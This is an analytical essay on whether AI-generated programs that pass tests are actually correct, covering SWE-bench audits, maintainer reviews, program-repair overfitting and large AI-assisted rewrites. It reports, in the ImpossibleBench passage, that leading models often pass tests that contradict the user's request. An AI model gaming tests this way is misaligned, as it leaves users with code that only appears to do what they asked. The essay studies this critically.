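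From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, which would lower the tools' average success rate by 6.4 percentage points (the paper's abstract has 6.2). The estimate counts only clear errors. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, it would be about 31%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from information missing from the reports, and running more tests would not reduce it.

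In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had a language model write extra tests, and two of the researchers checked by hand every case where a patch and the developers' solution gave different results. The team found 26 problems with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Verified. Tools had produced 584 patches that passed the original tests for these problems, and 15.7% of those patches failed the new tests. In SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of 300 problems, the team found 23 problems with inadequate tests, and 28.4% of the patches that had passed the original tests for them failed the new ones. These percentages cover only problems already known to have weak tests, so they aren't error rates for either benchmark as a whole.

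One of the weak tests was for Seaborn, another plotting library. It checked whether a function that fits a curve to x and y values could handle missing data. In the developers' test, both x and y had missing values. IBM's tool wrote a patch that removed the missing values from each list separately and stopped with an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the original test but failed when Yu and colleagues tried an input with missing values only in x.

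The two studies correct the score of what appears to be the same set of OpenHands patches by different amounts. The official score was 53.0%. Yu and colleagues lowered it to 51.8%, using UTBoost's new tests and a repaired version of the program that reads the test results. Wang and colleagues lowered it to 49.2% just by running tests that the projects already had, so UTBoost's tests probably missed many of the errors.

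In an older check, reported in *SWE-Bench+* (2024), people read the patches that a tool based on GPT-4 produced for SWE-bench Verified and found that 12.5% were incorrect and another 9.8% were incomplete. The tool solved only 22.4% of the problems, so these figures describe much weaker software than today's.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

The maintainers of an open-source project look after it and decide which changes go into it. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers from scikit-learn (machine learning), Sphinx (documentation) and pytest (software testing) to review patches for their own projects. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports on 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, without knowing who or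 what had written it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers, all of which the projects had already accepted. This time they accepted 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a rate of 34%, for example, would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Without it, the models' acceptance rates were one-third to one-half of their test scores.

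That is far more than the 11% that Wang and colleagues judged wrong, mainly because the maintainers applied a broader standard. They could reject a patch for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, but also for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. A badly written patch may still do what the user wanted on every input. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

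METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch passed if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' adjusted scores were again about half their test scores, so minor objections alone do not explain the gap.

The review was harsher than normal practice in that the models had a single attempt and could not respond to comments. It was more lenient in that maintainers disregarded missing tests, which they would normally require, and could not run the project's automatic checks. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and METR suggests that better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The study is good evidence that a test score overstates how many patches a project could use as they are, but weaker evidence of how often the patches misbehave.

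### Right answers and the rules behind them

The user who wants to keep only the first copy of each entry approved the output [1,2,3,4] for the input [1,2,3,2,4], and [3,1] for [3,1,3]. Both examples also fit a wrong rule, "delete the last entry that has already appeared". This rule also gives the right answer for [5,6,5] and any other list with exactly one repeat. On [3,1,3,1], it deletes only the final 1 and returns [3,1,3] instead of [3,1].

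Puzzles in the style of ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, raise the same problem. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Normally only the final grid counts. For *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues also asked for the rule in words. They gave puzzles from the ConceptARC collection to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and collected rules from people as well. They then classified the rules by hand according to whether they captured the idea behind the puzzle.

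This allows separate scores for the answer and the rule. A solver who stated the "last entry" rule for [5,6,5] would get full marks for the output, but a reader would see the mistake in the rule without needing another list. However, the rule a model states is part of its answer and may not describe how it produced the grid. Code generators don't have this problem, because the program is the rule. But someone still has to read the program, and many users approve tests to avoid doing that.

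### Tests that reject correct programs

In February 2026, OpenAI looked for correct programs that had failed their tests, whereas the re-examinations described so far looked for wrong programs that had passed. It audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

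| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests require a particular implementation that the description does not mention | 35.5% |
| The tests check extra features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one of these problems, a user of Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, wanted its diagrams to show the types programmers had declared. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests load that function by name. A patch that draws the right diagrams but has no function of that name fails before the tests start, although the user who wrote the report had no reason to care what the function was called.

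Another problem came from a change to SymPy that fixed three separate faults in one function. The benchmark's description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where one would expect more bad tests than elsewhere. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark, and the 362 problems that OpenAI did not audit may include more.

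METR found this kind of error much less often. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. The two studies also measured different things, since a test can be unfair even when the patches it rejects are wrong for some other reason.

A model that passes an unfair test may have learned the missing detail from its training data, which can include solutions to these problems because they come from public projects. One problem from Django, a framework for building websites, has tests that require a setting called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its own reviewers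 had considered almost impossible, which is evidence of memory rather than of understanding the requests.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but in July 2026 it published an audit of that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated overall that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

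That figure includes tests that were too strict or required behaviour that the request had left out, as well as tests that checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. It also includes descriptions that pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Weak tests were the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The detailed reviews covered only the tasks that the filter had picked out, so they could have missed faults in the other 445.

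The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 27.4% of the tasks were broken, only 72.6% were sound, so at least 7.7 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. Using the engineers' count, broken tasks would account for at least 14.4 points. Some of these passes could be due to weak tests, and others to lucky guesses or knowledge of the original project.

### Code fitted to the tests

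The tools in the SWE-bench studies could not see the tests used to evaluate them, but a system that works with approved tests can see them and keep changing a program until it passes. Passing is then weaker evidence that the program is right, even if every test is correct, as it also is when a program is chosen from many candidates.

Suppose a system works on 200 tasks. On 100 of them, each attempt has a 60% chance of producing a correct program and a 5% chance of producing a wrong one that passes the tests. The other 100 are too hard for the system to solve, but each attempt still has a 5% chance of producing a program that passes. The table compares making one attempt per task with making up to 50 and stopping as soon as a program passes.

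| | One attempt | Up to 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs that pass | 60 | 92 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 10 | 100 |
| Share of passing programs that are correct | 86% | 48% |

The tests are equally good in both columns, and a wrong program has the same chance of passing on each attempt. But with 50 attempts per task, the system finds a wrong program that passes the tests for 92 of the 100 tasks it cannot solve. If it also revises its code based on the failed tests, it may find such programs even faster.

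*Held-out tests*, which the system never uses while writing or choosing a program, restore much of the lost evidence. If they catch 90% of the wrong programs in the last column, 92 correct programs and 10 wrong ones remain, so 90% of the programs that pass are correct. As with fresh random inputs, the system needs new held-out tests after it revises a program in response to the old ones.

Researchers working on automated program repair, in which software tries to fix bugs, ran into this problem well before language models wrote code. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, tested two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair. Both delete pieces of a program, or copy pieces from one place to another, until it passes a given set of tests. The researchers collected 998 faulty programs that students had written for an introductory course. The six assignments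 were simple, such as finding the median of three numbers.

Each assignment had two independent sets of tests. The instructor wrote six to nine tests from the task description, and the researchers created another set, mostly with a code-analysis tool, to run every branch of a reference solution. They gave the repair tools one set and used the other to check the repaired programs.

The repaired programs were unlikely to pass a larger share of the held-out tests than the faulty originals had. If a program had already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. TrpAutoRepair often made such programs worse. Repairs were better when the tests covered more of the code and when the tools used the instructor's tests instead of the automatically generated ones.

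The tools did no worse than the students, who also overfitted to the tests. The students could not see the instructor's tests. After each submission, they learned only how many tests their program had passed, but they could submit as often as they liked. A score alone can therefore be enough for people to overfit a program to a set of tests.

In 2018, Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in repair tools that work out a fix from logical constraints instead of trying out edits. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that manually checked 84 patches from repair tools for Java programs. All 84 had passed their tests, but only 11 were correct.

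A language model can fit code to tests more directly than these tools, because it can read the expected outputs. It is hard to tell from a passing program whether the model did this, since a program that follows the request should pass the same tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) removes this uncertainty by changing coding tasks so that no program can satisfy both the request and the tests. For example, the request might be to keep the first copy of each value, while a test expects [1,3,4] for [1,2,3,2,4]. A program that follows the request returns [1,2,3,4] and fails, so any program that passes does not follow the request.

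Ideally, a model would pass none of the altered tasks. *ImpossibleBench* reports that leading models frequently passed them, and that stronger models generally did so more often. This makes a high pass rate harder to interpret when the model can see the tests, because the model may have satisfied some of them without doing what was requested.

Hiding the tests should largely prevent this, because nothing in the request alone would lead a model to return [1,3,4]. But a system that uses approved tests to work out what the user wants cannot hide them all. The request also should not always override the tests. If a user asks to "remove duplicates" and then approves [1,3,4], the test clarifies the request and the system should follow it. *ImpossibleBench* treats the request as correct by design, but in a real conversation either the request or the test may be wrong.

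A system could use some approved tests to choose the program and hold back the rest to check it. Suppose the user who wants first copies has approved the two examples from before, and the system uses only [1,2,3,2,4] → [1,2,3,4]. It might return a program that sorts the distinct values, which would fail the held-back test on [3,1,3]. Using both examples would make the system more likely to choose the right program, but would leave no independent test. With so few approved tests, holding one back removes much of the system's information about what the user wants.

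### Tests that no user approved

In all these studies of code, the tests came from a benchmark, and no user had approved them in a conversation about candidate programs. This probably made some of the errors more common. OpenAI points out that the tests in open-source projects often check one specific change, which developers may have discussed at length before accepting it. A model given only the original report does not have that discussion. A user who saw a test requiring a function called `get_annotation` could say that the name did not matter.

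A conversation might also have settled many of the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not judge. They suggest that tools should notice missing requirements and ask users about them. For the Matplotlib patch, it would have been enough to ask whether a reloaded figure should still have its canvas.

Other differences make the benchmarks' tests stronger. HumanEval has almost ten tests per problem and SWE-bench uses a project's own test files, while TiCoder's simulated users answered at most five questions. Developers who write tests for their own projects also know the code better than most people who approve a suggested output. The error rates from these studies therefore cannot be used to estimate the rates for programs that pass user-approved tests, which could be higher or lower. Measuring those rates would require asking the users who approved the tests about inputs they had not seen.

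## Reports from use

According to Mayer and colleagues, Flash Fill, released in Excel in 2013, was the first mass-market programming-by-example product. It fills cells with text and no formula, so the user can judge only the output.

In the prototype Excel add-ins that Gulwani and colleagues built, users corrected a wrong cell by typing the right text over it. The system added the correction to its examples and searched again for a program that fit them all. The add-ins could also run every program that still fit the examples on each row and highlight the rows where the outputs differed. If the programs were turning names into initials, this would highlight "Mary Ann Lee" but not "Ann Lee".

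John Walkenbach, known for his Excel textbooks, called Flash Fill "controversial". Mayer and colleagues quote his warning that most of the extracted data would be fine, but that users might miss the exceptions unless they examined the results very carefully. If 50 names in a column of 10,000 come out wrong, someone who checks 20 random rows has a 90% chance of seeing no mistake.

Microsoft later added a similar feature to PowerShell, its scripting language, for extracting data from text files. Expert users praised it but complained that they could not see what it was doing. Microsoft then added an option to display the generated program, and one of the experts responded, "If you can understand this, you're a better person than I am." Mayer and colleagues collected these comments to motivate their tool, FlashProg. The comments identify a real weakness, but they don't show how often people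 end up with bad data.

### Three rounds on a help forum

A forum user in Gulwani's paper wanted to extract phone numbers from a messy column. She began by posting a few examples, all similar to her first row, in which the number came straight after a closing bracket. The expert helping her needed three attempts.

| Round | The expert's program | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the 12 characters after the first "]" | "A FF MARILYN 30'S 865-000-0030" has no bracket |
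| 2 | Find the first hyphen, and take it with the 3 characters before it and the 8 after it | In "A GEDA-MARY 100MG 865-001-0020", the first hyphen is in the name, so the result is "EDA-MARY 100" |
| 3 | Find the first text of the form ???-???-????, where ? is any character | Nothing, on her data |

Both troublesome rows were in her spreadsheet from the start, but she noticed them only when a program failed on them. Exchanges like this often took several days on the forums. Gulwani's system took less than a tenth of a second per round on average, so a user who checks the results can discover an overlooked row much sooner.

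Gulwani calls the final program and its stricter variants, which accept only digits or only numbers starting with 865, "observationally equivalent" on the spreadsheet's data. They would come apart on rows like these two invented ones:

| New row | Any characters | Digits only | 865, then any characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A GEDA-ANN-MARIE 50MG 865-001-0031 | EDA-ANN-MARI | 865-001-0031 | 865-001-0031 |
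| A FF MARILYN 30'S 423-555-0142 | 423-555-0142 | 423-555-0142 | nothing |

This difference is harmless in a one-off task. Only the rows in front of the user matter, so if three programs produce the same correct column, any of them will do. She doesn't need to decide how the program should handle area codes other than 865. If she runs it on next month's file, she does need to decide, and her satisfaction with this month's column is no evidence that the program handles those codes the way she wants.

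Gulwani and colleagues proposed a separate workflow for people who need a reusable program. The system would show several programs that fit the examples, perhaps described in ordinary English, and explain how two of them differ by giving an input for which they produce different outputs.

### When three examples share a coincidence

Ashok Kumar, Guttula and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Intent Detection in User Provided Annotations for Programming by Examples Systems*, compared Excel with PROSE, Microsoft's framework for building tools that learn from examples. They set six tasks, each with three examples and one new input. Then they added a fourth example to each task and tried the same input again. These are four of the tasks:

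| Three examples | New input | Wanted | PROSE | Excel | Fourth example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD_12 → 12, BDJ_535 → 535, GE_443 → 443 | B_DS2345 | DS2345 | 2345 | DS2345 | AK_B121 → B121 |
| baiTree → bai, paiRcr → pai, cmiPrent → cmi | lmptFree | lmp | lmpt | lmpt | cm12Prent → cm1 |
| Mohan Mrinesh → Mr. Mohan, Abhil Mritha → Mr. Abhil, Johny Mrendash → Mr. Johny | Ramesh Bansal | Mr. Ramesh | Ba. Ramesh | Ba. Ramesh | John Sharma → Mr. John |
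| 07-07-1999 → 07-99, 02-02-1955 → 02-55, 10-10-2002 → 10-02 | 09-07-1995 | 07-95 | 09-95 | 09-95 | 10-11-2002 → 11-02 |

With three examples, PROSE gave the wrong output on all six tasks and Excel on four of them. With a fourth example, both were right on all six.

Each set of three examples contains a coincidence. In the last task, the first two numbers of every date are the same, so the examples can't show which one the user wants. In the third, every surname begins with "Mr", and both systems copied the title from the surname. Adding a single example without the coincidence helped, but adding two more with it would not have. On two tasks, Excel was right and PROSE was wrong from the same examples, so whether a coincidence causes an error also depends on how a product ranks candidate programs.

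The tasks can't be used to estimate either product's error rate, because Ashok Kumar and colleagues chose them as illustrations and tried only one new input for each. They also knew which example would rule out the coincidental pattern. To help users who don't know this, they trained a neural network to detect five kinds of ambiguity, such as outputs that all have the same length or start at the same position. The network was almost always right on artificial examples, but they did not test whether its warnings helped people choose a better example.

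### Programs written against thousands of tests

Some projects have thousands of tests before an AI system writes any code. Three developers have described how they used such tests to guide the work.

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Anthropic's Claude translate more than half a million lines of Bun's code from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The work took 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at a time, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. Bun's developers had written its tests in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could check both versions.

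JustHTML is a Python library that works out the structure of a web page from its source. Most of the difficulty is in handling pages with mistakes, and the HTML5 standard specifies what a browser should do with them. Stenström (2025) explains in *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents* that the public html5lib test suite already contained thousands of such cases. He worked on the library in his spare time for a couple of months, using several companies' models.

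In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini reported that sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000.

| | Bun | JustHTML | C compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 57,000 to 61,000, depending on the operating system | More than 8,500 | Several existing suites (Carlini gives no total) |
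| Share passed | 100% | 100% | 99% on most suites |
| Problems the tests missed or did not cover | 19 known regressions, all since fixed | Slow at first; crashes after Stenström removed code | Slow output; unreliable assembler and linker; some projects won't compile |
| Who or what checked the code | Copies of Claude, and Sumner | Stenström | Automatic tests and comparison with GCC, an established compiler |

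### What got past the tests

Most of Bun's regressions, meaning things that worked before a change and failed after it, came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a debugging check contained a call that also added a file to a list. Zig runs the contents of such a check in every build, while Rust omits them from the build that users get. Live updating of web pages therefore failed in some projects, although it worked in the developers' debugging build.

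Another regression came from a placeholder number that Claude had left in the code. It reduced the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. A test would have needed over 270,000 file names to reveal this.

An improvement could also fail the tests. One test passed only if Bun reported an error when reading a configuration file with 25,000 nested levels, which was too deep for the old version. The Rust version used less stack space, the memory that holds unfinished function calls, so it read the file successfully and failed the test. Like the tests that OpenAI criticised in SWE-bench, this one depended on a detail of one implementation.

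Most of the tests did not measure speed. Stenström's first parser passed the whole suite but was three times slower than html5lib, a Python parser already known for being slow. He discarded it and wrote a second, following the design of html5ever, a fast parser in Rust. The second parser also passed every test but was still slower than html5lib. It became faster than html5lib only after he gave a model tools to measure where the parser spent its time. Similarly, the C compiler produced less efficient programs with all its optimizations on than GCC did with all optimizations off.

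Other programmers have since used the same suite in other languages. A JavaScript version took Simon Willison 4.5 hours and passed 9,200 tests (*I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, 2025). In a comparison reported in *swift-justhtml* (Willison, 2025), the JavaScript parser took about 1.0 seconds, a Swift parser 1.3, the Python original 4.2 and html5ever 0.3. Much of the difference probably comes from the languages, but a parser can pass the tests at any of these speeds.

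Stenström measured which lines of his code the tests ran and found that they never ran large parts of it. He reasoned that the tests covered everything important, so he told the model to delete the code they didn't run. One component shrank from 786 lines to 453, and the parser became faster and still passed every test.

He then worried that he had removed too much, and had the model write a fuzzer, a program that generates strange inputs to provoke failures. The fuzzer broke the parser, so he had the model fix each failure and add a test for it, until the parser got through 3 million generated pages without crashing. He does not say how many of the crashes came from the deletions. A parser can also get through a strange page without crashing and still work out its structure incorrectly, which matters for security if another program relies on the result to remove harmful code.

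Bun's developers also kept looking for faults after the tests passed. They completed 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and dealt with what it found. A fuzzer ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 proposed fixes. None of the three accounts describes an outside security audit.

Code that passes its tests can also be hard to extend. Carlini found the C compiler's code reasonable but well below an expert's standard, and new features often broke old ones. Sumner reduced this risk by asking for a close translation, so that anyone who knew the old code could navigate the new code.

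### How far to trust the accounts

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objects to relying on Bun's tests. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough to catch those in a million new lines. Sumner's own figures give some support to this objection. He counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes, and the Zig version had presumably passed its tests with most of them present.

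For a translation, though, the tests mainly have to show that the new version behaves like the old one, which they can do even if both contain the same bugs. Sumner also had Rust's compiler as a check. Many of Bun's worst bugs came from using memory after releasing it or releasing it twice, and the compiler rejects such code before it runs. It doesn't enforce all of its memory rules in blocks that programmers mark as "unsafe", which hold about 4% of the new code.

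Kelley calls the new code "unreviewed", which is too strong. At least two copies of Claude reviewed each change, and Sumner read a lot of the code himself, though he does not claim to have read all of it. Kelley is not a neutral judge, since Bun was one of the best-known programs written in his language and his relationship with Sumner had broken down. The two also contradict each other about fuzzing. Sumner writes that Bun's team was already running a fuzzer around the clock before the translation, while Kelley writes that the team told him they were not fuzzing anything.

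Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on Bun, and Sumner says that it switched to the Rust version in June 2026 and "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which confirms that it was using the new version. This is good evidence that the Rust version works for Claude Code, but one program is unlikely to need everything Bun can do. The first stable release for everyone else came later that summer. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the C compiler's code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026).

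The three accounts come mostly from the developers themselves. Sumner and Carlini both work for Anthropic and describe its models. People are also more likely to write about projects that succeed than about ones they abandon, and Stenström nearly deleted his halfway through. The accounts show that language models can write large programs that pass demanding test suites, but three successes don't show how often such attempts work or how many faults remain in the programs.

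The developers also chose jobs that suited the method. Stenström recommends picking a project that already has a lot of tests. When the team behind Ladybird, a web browser, began an AI-assisted move to Rust, it started with parts of the browser's JavaScript engine that were fairly self-contained and had extensive tests (Willison, 2026).

More importantly, somebody had already settled what these programs should do. Bun's old version defined how the new one should behave, and the HTML5 standard and its tests did the same for JustHTML. Carlini used GCC as an oracle when his compiler had to compile Linux. All 16 copies of Claude kept running into the same bug, because the parts of Linux have to work together. He therefore had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler the rest. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in the files the new compiler had compiled.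 If it failed, he narrowed down the location of the fault by giving the new compiler fewer of those files in further trials.

Carlini warns that "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done". His compiler could not produce small enough code for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The output was over 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32, so the compiler uses GCC for that step.

A test suite can also describe something other than what most users want. When Stenström ran the html5lib tests on other parsers, lxml, one of the most popular in Python, passed 1%. Its users evidently don't need it to treat broken pages exactly as the standard requires.

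### With only five tests

A user who approves five tests can borrow some of this method if the new program replaces an old one. Suppose a shop has a script that removes duplicates from its mailing list. A system could run the script and its replacement on every list from the past year, and the owner would have to check only the lists where the results differ. Some differences may come from bugs in the old script, and the owner then has to decide whether to keep the old behaviour. Sumner's team faced this choice with some texts that ended in a stray byte. The Zig version ignored the byte, the Rust version crashed, and the team restored the old behaviour.

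When there is no old program, the user decides something with each answer that nobody had decided before. Five answers specify very little compared with the tests in these projects. Bun's suite makes about 1.4 million checks, or 2.6 for every line of the original Zig, and still missed 19 regressions. At the same density, a ten-line function would have 26 checks.

Fuzzing is useful even for a small function, because a system can detect a crash without being given the correct output. It could run the chosen program on thousands of random lists and show the user only those that make it crash or take too long. Fuzzing would not reveal a misreading of "remove duplicates", because deleting every copy of a repeated value is no more likely to cause a crash or a delay than keeping the first copy.

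Stenström's rule for deleting code would be dangerous here. A program that keeps first copies might have an extra line that stops it from merging 1 with `True`. If all five approved tests use ordinary integers, that line may never run. A tool that followed his rule would then delete it, the program would still pass all five tests, and the user whose data file contains both values would lose entries.
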